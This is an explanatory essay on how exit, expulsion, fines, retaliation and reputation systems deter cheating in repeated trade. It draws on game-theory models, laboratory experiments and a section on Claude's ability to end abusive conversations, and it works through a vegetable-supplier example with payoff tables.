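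Leaving limits cheating without eliminating it. People seem to reach a similar mixture of cooperation and cheating. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reports an experiment in which participants who could opt out cooperated 56 percent of the time on average over 60 rounds. Population size also matters. Ashlock and colleagues note that cheats can escape punishment in a large population by moving from partner to partner, but risk running out of partners in a small one.

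In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) keep the random pool but allow much more complicated strategies, which can also change how they treat a partner based on their history together. In this setting, the option to leave can also help defectors. If everyone cooperates from the first meeting, a player can defect, leave at once, and do the same to the next partner, earning the highest possible payoff every round. A population that always cooperates with new partners is therefore never stable, but a probation period at the start of each partnership can solve the problem.

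Even so, the average level of cooperation was 42 percent higher when players could leave, across the range of payoffs and continuation probabilities that Graser and colleagues simulated. They caution that the figure depends on the range they chose, but cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it at every point they tried.

They also compare leaving a cheat with staying and defecting from then on. When cheats are very rare, staying limits them better, because it keeps the cheat with a partner who will never cooperate again, while leaving frees it to exploit somebody else. When cheats are more common, leaving works better, because cooperators find one another and stay together, and the cheats mostly meet other cheats. Wherever cooperation survived in direct competition between the two strategies, the players who left did better than those who stayed and defected.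 Still, if the catering firm leaves without warning others, it passes its problem on to the next buyer.

None of these arrangements lasts forever in the simulations. When everyone cooperates, nobody has to leave, so players that have lost the ability to leave do just as well as the rest. They can spread by chance, and once there are enough of them, cheats can spread too. Players can lose the tendency to answer cheating with defection in the same way, because it is also rarely used when everyone cooperates.

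A player may also leave for a while and come back. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) models a fixed group whose members choose each round whether to pay into a shared pot (cooperate), take a share without paying (defect), or opt out for a small safe income. Players who opt out can rejoin the same group in any later round. In simulations of competition among all strategies that respond only to the previous round, three types dominated the population more than 96 percent of the time, although they made up less than 1 percent of the available strategies. All three keep cooperating as long as everyone does. They respond to a defection with a sequence of opting out and defecting, then return to cooperation within three rounds.

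Cooperation reached 93.9 percent with these strategies available and 71.5 percent when the researchers removed them. The strategies can also sustain cooperation when the gains from it are small. In a group of three, they can do so when the pot grows by only 29 percent, if the safe income is low enough. The leading strategy for games without an exit needs 50 percent. These results are encouraging for an agent that would rather suspend a partner than drop it, so that an innocent partner can soon trade again. But the strategies defect as well as opt out, so suspension alone may not work as well.

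### A chatbot that can end the conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced that two versions of its Claude chatbot could end a chat with a persistently abusive user. The company developed the feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considered the feature a precaution with few drawbacks. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could.

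Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to end one if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that when a reporter tried to trigger the feature, the model kept chatting.

By November 2026 the feature also covered Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. A rule that took effect on November 12 bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the models. The company limits the ban to extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Ending the conversation remains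 the company's main response to such abuse.

Ending a chat can deter very little, because the user can usually open a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message in the old chat and continue from there. The user's other conversations are also unaffected. An abusive user is therefore much like the cheat in a random pool, who always finds a new partner that knows nothing of its past. If the next chat is as good as the last, the threat of losing this one gives the user no reason to behave well, however much they value future chats. A programmer who swears at Claude halfway through a long task might dislike the interruption, but someone who enjoys the abuse loses almost nothing.

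Anthropic's main purpose for the feature is to let the model leave a potentially distressing exchange. By that standard, ending the chat succeeds even if the user's behavior never changes. Similarly, a buyer may leave because it expects more short deliveries, whether or not the supplier learns anything from it.

Losing the account would be worse for the user. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic can also warn users, slow or limit their access, and suspend or close their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* points out that it is unclear whether the company will ban people for cruelty to Claude. A banned user's outside option would be a rival chatbot, which may be nearly as good for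 someone who only wants a target for insults, but considerably worse for someone whose work is built around Claude.

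## Expelling a member from a group

A group can cut off more of an aggressor's alternatives than one company or customer can. If every buyer in a marketplace threatens to stop dealing with the supplier, they may deter it when a single buyer could not. But each buyer that follows through gives up a useful trading partner, especially if the supplier promises to reform, so members need a reason to carry out the expulsion.

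### Why members carry out an expulsion

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open their paper with a parable about this problem. Members of a tribe can each fish for a bare living or hunt together for much more, but hunters must by custom share their meat with everyone, so nobody hunts. The elders then order the tribe to drive anyone who avoids the hunt into the wilderness to die. On the first day, a man named Uurguu stays behind. The tribe expels him, even though he argues that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow and that everyone will have more meat if he stays.

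Their model shows how this can be rational. A group plays a known number of rounds, each with two phases. First, any member can expel any other with a single vote. The remaining members then play a many-player prisoner's dilemma and share the output equally. An expelled player sits out that round and can then return, unless someone votes against it again.

Four assumptions matter most. First, cooperators produce more per head in a larger group, so losing one hurts everybody who remains. Second, if everyone defects, group size makes no difference. Third, voting doesn't lower a player's payoff. Fourth, an outcast does worse than a member of a group in which everyone defects, by more than a player can gain by defecting once.

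Hirshleifer and Rasmusen then suppose that all players follow a strategy they call Banishment:

- Cooperate in every round except the last, and defect in the last.
- Vote to expel anyone who has just broken the rules, and nobody else.
- Count it as breaking the rules if a player spares someone it should have voted against, or votes against someone who did nothing wrong.

(A player that has just broken a voting rule also defects in the phase that follows, since the others will expel it anyway.)

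The strategy works because of the last round, which normally ruins cooperation. Everyone defects in that round, so extra members add nothing and the group loses nothing by expelling someone just before it. Members can therefore credibly threaten to expel anyone who defects in the second-to-last round. Players would lose more from expulsion than they would gain by defecting, so nobody defects in the second-to-last round.

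In earlier rounds an expulsion does hurt the group, which loses someone who would have gone back to cooperating. Sparing a cheat would therefore benefit the whole group a little, but only the member who does it is penalized. That member also usually achieves nothing, since any other member's vote is enough to remove the cheat. The lenient member then faces expulsion in the next round, anyone who spares the lenient member faces expulsion in turn, and so on.

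The threat of expulsion is weakest at the vote before the last round, when members neither lose nor gain by expelling a cheat and so have no particular reason to do it. If they had to pay even a small fee to vote, they would not bother, and every earlier threat would fail too. If they could divide up the outcast's property, they would expel innocent members as well. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's remedy is "a little morality", meaning that members get a small amount of pleasure from voting against someone who broke the rules. Cooperation until the last round then becomes the only equilibrium. Altruism could undermine it, because an altruist might be unwilling to hurt even a cheat.

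Some people seem willing to pay a little to punish. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, successive generations of players received advice from earlier ones. In one series where punishing cost a cent, punishment had died out by the fourth generation but then recovered and settled at three to seven punishers per generation.

This remedy is awkward for an AI agent because Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe their moral players as wanting to reduce wrongdoers' welfare, which is close to the spite that Macé and colleagues warn against. However, the model requires only a small payoff from casting the vote. An agent with a slight preference for following rules it has accepted would vote the same way, without caring whether the outcast suffers.

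### How badly off the outcast must be

Whether the threat of expulsion works depends heavily on the assumption about outcasts, as the payoffs from the vegetable trade show. Suppose that each member of a trading group earns 3 a week when everyone is honest, 5 when it alone cheats, and 1 when everyone cheats. If the members know which week is the last, they all cheat that week and earn 1. A member that cheats alone the week before gains 2, so the threat of expulsion deters it only if an outcast earns at least 2 less than the others in the last week, which means −1 or lower.

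A supplier might earn −1 if it has to keep paying rent on an idle warehouse, but many suppliers could close down or find other work. The tribe in the parable drives Uurguu away from the lake, where he could have fished. This goes beyond refusing to share, because it leaves him materially worse off than if nobody had ever hunted.

Making an exclusion longer can partly make up for its being mild. If an outcast earns 0 a week, members will still cheat in both of the last two weeks, but someone excluded for those two weeks loses 2 in total, which can deter cheating in the week before them. If an outcast earns 1 a week, the same as a member earns when everyone cheats, then exclusion during those weeks takes nothing away, however long it lasts. Calculating players will then cheat from the first week.

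Milder exclusion has a better chance when nobody knows which week will be the last. Suppose the group excludes a cheat for L weeks, during which it earns 1 a week, and then lets it return to honest trade at 3. Cheating gains it 2 now and costs it 2 in each of the L weeks, so exclusion deters it when

2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᴸ).

One week of exclusion is never enough, because losing 2 next week matters less to the supplier than gaining 2 today. Two weeks are enough if δ is at least about 0.62. If the supplier can earn 2 elsewhere, exclusion costs it only 1 a week, so the group has to exclude it for at least three weeks.

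| Length of exclusion | Lowest δ if the outcast earns 1 a week | Lowest δ if the outcast earns 2 a week | Innocent members excluded by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Never enough | Never enough | 1% at any time |
| 2 weeks | 0.62 | Never enough | 2% at any time |
| 3 weeks | 0.54 | 0.81 | 3% at any time |
| 5 weeks | 0.51 | 0.71 | 5% at any time |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 0.67 | 63% after 100 weeks |

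The last column assumes that the group wrongly expels 1 percent of its innocent members each week, perhaps because it mistakes lost deliveries for theft. An innocent member then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of lasting 100 weeks without being expelled. If expulsion is permanent, the other 63 percent are gone by then. With two-week exclusions, only about 2 percent of innocent members are excluded at any one time.

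Most of the deterrence comes from the first few weeks of exclusion. When an excluded supplier earns 1, extending exclusion from two weeks to forever deters only those additional suppliers whose δ is between 0.5 and 0.62. A supplier with a δ of 0.9 would already have been honest, so the extension only makes a mistaken exclusion much worse for it.

A drawback of short exclusions is that a cheat they fail to deter keeps coming back. A group can deal with this by expelling members permanently on their third offense. At the same error rate, and with two-week exclusions for the first two offenses, this would permanently remove about 7 percent of innocent members in 100 weeks instead of 63 percent. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and a supplier whose deliveries always travel on a bad road would run a much higher risk of wrongful expulsion.

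### When the group enforces a bad rule

Banishment can enforce a bad rule. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example in which six players choose in each of two rounds between a customary practice and a better one. Each player gets 25 per round if all six follow the custom and 100 if all six choose the better practice. A player who breaks with the custom alone gets 40, so without expulsion everyone would choose the better practice in both rounds and earn 200 each.

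Now suppose that the players expel anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, and that an outcast gets −150 in the second. A player who follows the custom earns 25 and then 100, for a total of 125, while one who breaks it earns 40 and then −150, for a total of −110. Everyone therefore follows a custom that leaves them all worse off. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that a group could use expulsion to enforce a refusal to hire Black workers or a readiness to fight duels.

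The same players could instead settle on never expelling anyone, and they would all prefer that. But a group can get stuck with a bad rule for historical reasons, and a member who sees the problem cannot safely ignore the rule on their own.

Competitors have an even simpler motive for misusing expulsion, because sellers gain when a rival disappears. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out that the difficulty among competitors is preventing the expulsion of members who did nothing wrong. They cite earlier research on medical societies that expelled doctors associated with price-cutting. If the suppliers in a vegetable marketplace could vote each other out, they might well expel whoever charged the least. Buyers would usually be safer judges, because they lose out when a good supplier is expelled.

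### What people do with a vote to expel

In laboratory experiments, people use the power to expel fairly sensibly. Most of the experiments are public goods games, which use a shared pot like the one in Qu and colleagues' model but let players choose how much to pay in. Contributing everything is best for the group, but each player earns more by holding back. Players see what everyone contributed, so they can identify a free rider without relying on gossip.

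Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, recruited 128 students at Brown University and put them in groups of 16. Each player received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 periods, and every dollar contributed to the pot paid 20 cents to each member. After every period except the last, members could vote to expel others, and half the votes were enough to expel someone. Expelled players spent the remaining periods together in a separate group, where they received 5 dollars a period. Each vote for a successful expulsion cost the voter a quarter of an experimental dollar, worth about one US cent.

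Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 percent of the money in the first period to 8 percent in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion, they started at 83 percent and reached almost 98 percent in the twelfth period. Groups playing the expulsion game for a second time contributed everything in periods 10 to 13. Average earnings also rose, even when expelled members were included.

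The groups achieved this with an average of fewer than three expulsions per game. Everyone they expelled was either the lowest contributor or a next-lowest contributor expelled at the same time. Votes that fell short of expelling a player also helped, because players who received them usually contributed more in the next period.

Players who cared only about money, and knew that the others did too, would never have voted to expel anyone. Voting cost money, and most of the expelled members had still been contributing something, on average just over 6 dollars in their last period in the group. Had those contributions continued, each remaining member would have received about 1.20 dollars from them every period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people have other motives, such as annoyance at free riders, and that these motives made the threat of expulsion credible.

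A member who withheld all 10 dollars gained 8, while an outcast received 5 dollars less per period. By this calculation, fear of expulsion could keep a selfish player contributing through period 13, when expulsion would mean losing 10 dollars over the two remaining periods, but not in period 14, when it would mean losing only 5. In the groups playing for a second time, contributions slipped only slightly in period 14, so people cooperated a little longer than the calculation implies. Contributions then fell sharply in period 15, when no vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that contributions fall less at the end of experiments in which players can talk to each other, and suspect that the threat of expulsion had left little room for trust to develop.

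In a game with a known end, expulsion should fail as a deterrent if outcasts earn no less than they would if everyone defected. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) tested a case like this with 96 students in Bonn, in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*. Groups of six played ten periods in which members could vote to expel someone and ten in which they could not, in varying order. Each member received 10 tokens a period, and each token put in the pot paid 0.6 tokens to everyone in the group. Expulsion was permanent, but an outcast still received 10 tokens a period, the same as a member would earn if nobody contributed.

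Exclusion raised contributions anyway. After the first periods, the remaining members contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens, and the average was about 70 percent when outcasts were counted as contributing nothing. Without expulsion, contributions declined sharply. Evidently many of the students did not reason backward from the last period, or did not expect the others to. The published version (2010) reports that contributions rose significantly except in the first and last periods, and that the net effect on earnings was positive.

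It cost these groups more, though. They expelled 33 of the 96 players, although losing someone who would have contributed everything cost each remaining member 6 tokens a period. Four were expelled in each of the last two periods, when there was little or no future cooperation left to protect. Voting was free, and some members probably voted just out of anger.

Other experiments vary how long the threat lasts. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could expel others only after round 5 of 15. Adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds before that vote. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, 2019) studied groups that could choose whether to have an exclusion rule. A substantial and growing share of groups voted for the rule, and it raised contributions by about 80 percent,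 according to a summary in *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021).

### When the outcast comes back

The arithmetic above favors short exclusions if returning members resume honest trade. *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) examined what returning members do. In Lyon, 208 participants played in groups of four for 20 periods. Each group started every period with a shared account of 80 units, from which each member could take up to 20. Each member earned 0.4 units for every unit left in the account. It took two votes to exclude a member, who then earned only 10 units a period.

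If everybody else left the account alone, a member who took 20 units gained 12, but a member excluded for one period lost 22. Exclusion was much harsher than in the vegetable example, so a single period should have been enough to deter a patient player. Longer exclusion still worked better. Members took an average of 16.9 units when exclusion was impossible, 10.1 when it lasted one period and 5.0 when it lasted three. When the group chose the length by vote, they took 7.3. Average earnings hardly changed in any version, because the excluded members' losses offset the remaining members' gains.

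Most players took less after returning than they had before their exclusion. When the rules fixed the length of exclusion, players excluded for three periods took about four units less than those excluded for one, after adjusting for their earlier behavior. But when the group chose the length, players excluded for two or three periods took about three units more than those excluded for one.

A similar difference appeared in what Solda and Villeval call total revenge, in which a returning member votes to exclude everyone else.

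| How long the player was out | Total revenge when the rules fixed the length | Total revenge when the group chose the length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 43% | 8% |
| 2 periods | Not an option | 50% |
| 3 periods | 27% | 46% |

Solda and Villeval attribute this to intentions. A group seems lenient if it chooses one period when it could have chosen three, and hostile if it chooses three. Groups also gave longer exclusions to persistent offenders, who may have been quicker to take revenge anyway. This may explain part of the gap, but the gap remains after controlling for how much each player took. A marketplace that wants expelled suppliers to return as honest traders might therefore publish fixed exclusion lengths, or visibly give less than the maximum for a first offense.

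Baier and colleagues studied theft rather than contributions. In their experiment, 444 students in Innsbruck played 15 periods in teams of four. Each player divided ten tokens between producing and stealing, and each token spent on stealing took 15 units from a teammate. In the main version, two members were more productive than the other two, so the less productive pair had more to gain from theft. Two votes were enough to exclude a member for one period.

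The possibility of exclusion reduced theft from 5.7 to 3.5 tokens per player. Returning players stole more on average than the rest of the team, but less than they had before they were excluded. They did not steal more out of revenge, but they cast more votes to exclude others in the period of their return (1.57, compared with 0.93 among players who had not been excluded). Once Baier and colleagues controlled for other influences, only the less productive players showed this increase.

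Players whom a team had excluded more often in the past also received more votes for exclusion, even when compared with players who were stealing the same amount. The result held when Baier and colleagues used a player's average theft over the whole game, so the teams were not simply reacting to a longer history of theft. Baier and colleagues call this a stigma and warn that it can create a cycle of exclusion and revenge. A supplier formally expelled from the marketplace for two weeks could in practice be excluded for much longer.

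The less productive players also earned less with exclusion, averaging 14.16 euros compared with 16.06 without it. The more productive players earned slightly more with exclusion, though the difference could be due to chance. Players of each type voted to exclude the other type more often than their own. Exclusion can therefore reduce cheating while mainly benefiting members who were already better off.

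### Fines and striking back

A group might avoid some of these problems by fining a cheat and letting it stay. Suppose the marketplace holds a deposit from each supplier. To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of imposing it must exceed the 2 that a supplier gains by cheating, as with the threat of sabotage. The buyers keep a useful supplier, and the fine deters cheating even when the supplier knows it is the last week, as long as the marketplace still holds the deposit.

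Hirshleifer and Rasmusen agree that a group able to impose fines can easily enforce cooperation, since the other members gain from each fine and so willingly collect it. But many groups have no legal right to take a member's property and can only stop dealing with that member. Fines also give the group a reason to find more offenses, because it profits from each one. A fine beyond the cost of the missing crates is also retaliation, although mild if the supplier accepted the terms when it joined.

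Many laboratory experiments use a cruder punishment than this, in which a player pays to destroy part of another's earnings and nobody receives the money. In a well-known experiment by Fehr and Gächter, this option roughly tripled contributions in groups whose membership changed every period, but the targets had no chance to retaliate. Nikiforakis (2004) gave targets that chance in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*. Groups of four played for ten periods, and each player started every period with 20 units. After seeing the contributions, players could pay to cut each other's earnings, and anyone targeted could then pay to retaliate.

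In groups that changed every period, targets retaliated after a quarter of the 136 punishments, which was enough to remove most of the benefit of punishing. Contributions averaged 3.77 units with punishment and counter-punishment, compared with 3.59 without either. People punished less because they feared retaliation, so free riders had little reason to worry about being punished. In the published version (2008), Nikiforakis concludes that cooperation breaks down when targets can retaliate, and that groups earn less than they would with no punishment at all. In a similar game, Andrighetto et al. found that contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not counter-punishment was possible.

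Expulsion gives the target less opportunity to respond. An outcast in these experiments cannot vote or steal until it returns, or ever, if expulsion is permanent. A real supplier expelled from a marketplace could still sabotage it from outside, so this advantage depends on how much access the supplier loses. Expulsion can also keep a member's feuds from spreading to the group. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe clans in nineteenth-century highland Albania that had to avenge any wrong to a member. Some clans expelled members whose recklessness had become a liability, and by custom a clan was not answerable for what an expelled member did.

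Punishment seems to achieve even less between two players. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2008), pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each could cooperate, defect, or pay to make the other lose money. The option to punish increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings. Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) reports that the five highest earners among the 104 students never punished, while the lowest earners tended to punish most. The highest earners cooperated with cooperators and responded to defection by defecting.

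That pattern does not prove that punishing made people poor, since players who met more cheats had both lower earnings and more reason to punish. But *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion. In its two-player game, defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them any more likely to cooperate, and sometimes made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

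*When Punishment Pays* objects that results from pairs are weak evidence about punishment in general. With only two players, someone who stops cooperating hurts only the cheat, so a separate punishment is unnecessary. In a larger group, a member who stops contributing hurts everyone, including those who cooperated, so punishment is useful because it can target one person. The objection is fair, but expulsion can also target one person. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments monetary punishment raised contributions almost to the maximum but did not increase earnings after its cost was subtracted, whereas expulsion increased earnings in their own groups.

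## Telling others what happened

In most expulsion experiments, members could see what everyone in their group had contributed. In a marketplace, usually only the supplier and its customer know about the ten missing crates. Other buyers won't know to avoid the supplier unless someone tells them what happened.

### How one refusal becomes many

Suppose a supplier serves twenty buyers in turn, one a week, and earns 1 instead of 3 in any week when the buyer won't cooperate. If it cheats one buyer and only that buyer stops cooperating, the supplier gains 2 now and loses 2 every twentieth week. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the supplier's discount factor is at least 0.966. If the victim tells the other nineteen buyers and they also stop cooperating, the supplier loses 2 every week, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough.

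Reports matter even more when the supplier never meets the same buyer twice, because no victim can then deter it by leaving. Let q be the probability that a cheat leads to a report that later buyers hear and believe. If that happens, the supplier loses all cooperation and earns 1 a week from then on. Otherwise it carries on earning 3. A supplier that cheats once therefore expects

5 + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3] / (1 − δ),

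compared with 3 / (1 − δ) from honesty. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and simplifying shows that honesty does at least as well when

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q).

The threshold is the same for a supplier that plans to go on cheating until someone reports it.

| Chance that a cheat is reported (q) | Lowest δ if a reported supplier earns 1 a week | Lowest δ if it still earns 2 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0.50 | 0.67 |
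| One time in two | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One time in ten | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A report hurts the supplier only if the victim notices the cheat, the victim tells someone, the news reaches the supplier's later customers, and those customers believe it. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, q is only about 0.41, and δ must be at least 0.71. If victims report only one cheat in ten, q cannot exceed 0.1, however widely those reports spread.

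### Reputation and the problem of justified refusal

Biologists call this arrangement indirect reciprocity. An agent helps those who have helped others, and third parties then help it in return. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models it with a game simpler than the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players meet at random, and one can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Every player has a public image score, which goes up by one when the player helps and down by one when the player refuses. Players help anyone whose score is at or above a minimum, which differs from player to player.

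In one simulation, helpers lost a tenth of what recipients gained, and each of 100 players took part in only 2.5 meetings per generation on average, so the same two almost never met again. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of helping anyone with a score of zero or more. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed random changes of strategy, however, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. As in the simulations of leaving, players who cooperated with everyone could spread by chance, and defectors then exploited them. In the model, cooperation also requires that the probability of knowing the other player's score exceed c/b, the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If helpers lose half of what recipients gain, players must know the score in more than half of their meetings.

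Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows more generally that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, and the community revises these labels systematically. Kandori also proposed a scheme for communities that cannot tell who cheated, in which anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else. The original cheat eventually suffers, but so do all the innocent traders.

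Much depends on how the community revises the labels. Suppose all the other agents know that the vegetable supplier is a cheat. The supplier asks the catering firm to lend it a van for a day, and the firm refuses. A week later the firm asks a bakery for a similar favor.

Under image scoring, refusing the supplier lowered the catering firm's score. If the firm started at zero, the bakery will now refuse to help it, which lowers the bakery's own score. The supplier's cheating can thus set off a chain of refusals among agents that did nothing wrong. A firm that foresees this will lend the van to protect its score, and the supplier then loses nothing by cheating. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out that image scoring penalizes the refusals it prescribes to deter cheating. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts later work showing that image scoring also cannot keep cooperation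 stable once players sometimes fail to help when they meant to.

The remedy is to judge a refusal partly by whom the agent refused. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the economist Robert Sugden's "standing" model, in which everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone in good standing. The catering firm can then refuse the supplier and still get help from the bakery. Under a stricter rule, stern judging, agents also lose good standing by helping a cheat.

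| Rule | If the catering firm refuses the supplier | If the catering firm helps the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Its score falls | Its score rises |
| Simple standing | It keeps its good standing | It keeps its good standing |
| Stern judging | It keeps its good standing | It loses its good standing |

Simple standing and stern judging both belong to a set of norms that researchers call the leading eight. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified them in a systematic search for norms that keep nearly everyone cooperating and that no rare alternative strategy can invade. According to Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, all eight share four principles:

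- Agents in good standing help each other, and doing so preserves their standing.
- An agent that refuses to help someone in good standing loses its own.
- An agent in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing its own.
- An agent in bad standing can recover by helping someone in good standing.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) explains that there are eight norms because these principles leave three cases open: a good agent helping a bad one, a bad agent helping another bad one, and a bad agent refusing to help another bad one. Each action can be either approved or disapproved of, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

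*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) ranks simple standing as the most lenient of this set and stern judging as the most rigorous. The choice between them affects whether exclusion harms third parties. Under stern judging, the bakery must refuse to deal with the catering firm for lending the supplier a van, although the firm cheated nobody. This puts the same pressure on the firm as a buyer who refuses to deal with anyone who still deals with the supplier. Under simple standing, the firm faces no such pressure, but it still has a reason to refuse the supplier, because it would lose the use of the van without improving its reputation. The weakness of simple standing is that the supplier's friends can keep helping it without losing standing. An agent that wants to avoid coercing bystanders should probably accept that weakness.

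Both rules need more information than image scoring does. Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone always agrees about every reputation. But if the bakery has not heard about the supplier's cheating, it will think the catering firm turned away an honest trader. An agent that refuses a cheat should therefore record its reason where others can check it. People may still not accept the refusal as justified, since Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether they do.

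### Why a victim might keep quiet

These models assume that others find out when someone cheats. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) ask whether the victim would want to tell anyone. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol each trade with the other two, and each pair meets in private at random times. When two meet, they can show each other true records of their past dealings or hide them, but they cannot forge them. They also choose how much to trade. If both are honest when trading at level a, each earns a, while someone who cheats an honest partner earns a + a². The extra gain from cheating, a², grows faster with the level of trade than the profit from honesty does.

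Suppose each pair meets once a week on average, and the traders value a steady income of 1 a week at 10 today. If Ann and Bob rely only on the threat to stop trading with each other, they can sustain a level of at most 10, where cheating gains 100 but ends a partnership worth 100. If everyone had to reveal everything, a cheat would lose both partners, and the level could rise to 20.

Now suppose that traders can hide their records, and that they ostracize known cheats forever. Ann cheats Bob, who then meets Carol, who hasn't heard about it. If Bob tells her, both will shun Ann. Bob and Carol can then trust each other only up to level 10, because each has just one partner left to lose. Telling the truth gives Bob 10 today and 100 from later trade, for a total of 110.

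If Bob says nothing, Carol believes that he still has two partners to lose, so she trades at the usual higher level. At level 13, he can earn 13 + 169, or 182, by cheating her, so he keeps quiet and cheats. He does this because losing Ann for good has left him with less reason to be honest, not because he wants to protect her or fears her. He does at least as well by telling the truth only at level 10 or below, and the traders could have reached that level without any reports.

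Ali and Miller prove that the same limit applies to larger groups. When traders ostracize cheats permanently and can choose whether to report them, no trader can expect to earn more than under two-party enforcement. The proof relies on the extreme case where everyone except a trader's current partner has already cheated that trader. In a marketplace with hundreds of suppliers, the victim of a single cheat still has many partners to lose and would probably tell the truth, so the limit may matter less in large markets than the theorem implies.

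Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to tell others what Ann did. If Ann will eventually return, he can expect to trade with her again, and he would risk being an outcast when she comes back if he cheated Carol. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism can support more trade than permanent ostracism in groups of four or more, if the traders are patient enough. In their scheme, each outcast returns at its own random time. If all the outcasts returned together, Bob could cheat Carol without missing any trade with Ann, and the scheme would do no better than two-party enforcement.

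An excluded trader could also earn readmission. Ali and Miller describe a three-trader version in which a guilty trader redeems itself by working honestly while its partner cheats. In the vegetable trade, the supplier would make one full delivery without payment, earning 0 that week, and then return to earning 3. Cheating would gain it 2 now and lose it 3 a week later, which would deter any supplier with a δ of at least 0.67. A single week of exclusion, in which the supplier would earn 1, would deter nobody. The free delivery would also compensate the buyer for the missing crates.

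Public records can make permanent ostracism work. Ali and Miller consider traders who sign and time-stamp a notice before each deal and file it in a public register. If Ann and Bob file a notice, everyone knows that they met, so Bob looks suspicious if he won't show what happened. But this works only if traders can prove what each side did. If they can prove only that they met, Ann and Bob will both claim that the deal went well. A marketplace for AI agents could easily log every order and payment, but the log would not prove how much of each order arrived.

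### When only one side can cheat

Bob keeps quiet because he wants to cheat Carol. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) shows that this problem disappears when only one side of each trade can gain by cheating. For example, buyers might pay first, and sellers then decide how much to deliver. A buyer that underpays gets nothing, so sellers don't need to worry about its honesty or how many other partners it could lose. The buyer can therefore report a cheating seller without making anyone trust it less.

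In such a market, permanent ostracism supports as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth, even when buyers cannot prove their claims. When both sides can cheat, it again supports no more trade than two-party enforcement does.

The catering firm paid the supplier before the crates arrived, so buyers in this trade should be reliable witnesses. If the firm starts counting crates before it pays, it protects itself from short deliveries but can also keep the crates and refuse to pay. The suppliers then have nothing to gain by cheating, so their reports about buyers become more reliable than buyers' reports about them. A marketplace that adopts a new form of denial may therefore need to change whose reports it relies on.

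Ali and Miller find some support for this in the history of eBay. Before buyers paid through PayPal, buyers and sellers could both cheat, and the ratings they gave each other were unreliable. Once PayPal could secure the buyer's payment, buyers no longer needed to be rated, and their feedback about sellers now affects what those sellers earn. Ali and Miller also describe manufacturers whose contracts bound suppliers in detail but left the manufacturers free to take a supplier's invention and offer the work to others. One manufacturer set up a council where its suppliers could talk to each other, which made it easier for them to learn if it cheated one of them.

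The result has limits that matter for AI agents. It fails if the same agent sometimes buys and sometimes sells, because a buyer that knows about a cheat may keep quiet until it can profit as a seller. Sellers may also be unreliable witnesses about their competitors. Buyers neither lose nor gain by telling the truth, so they could stay silent if reporting takes even a little effort or expense, or if they fear revenge. A buyer might also threaten a false report to get better terms.

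### Gossip in the laboratory

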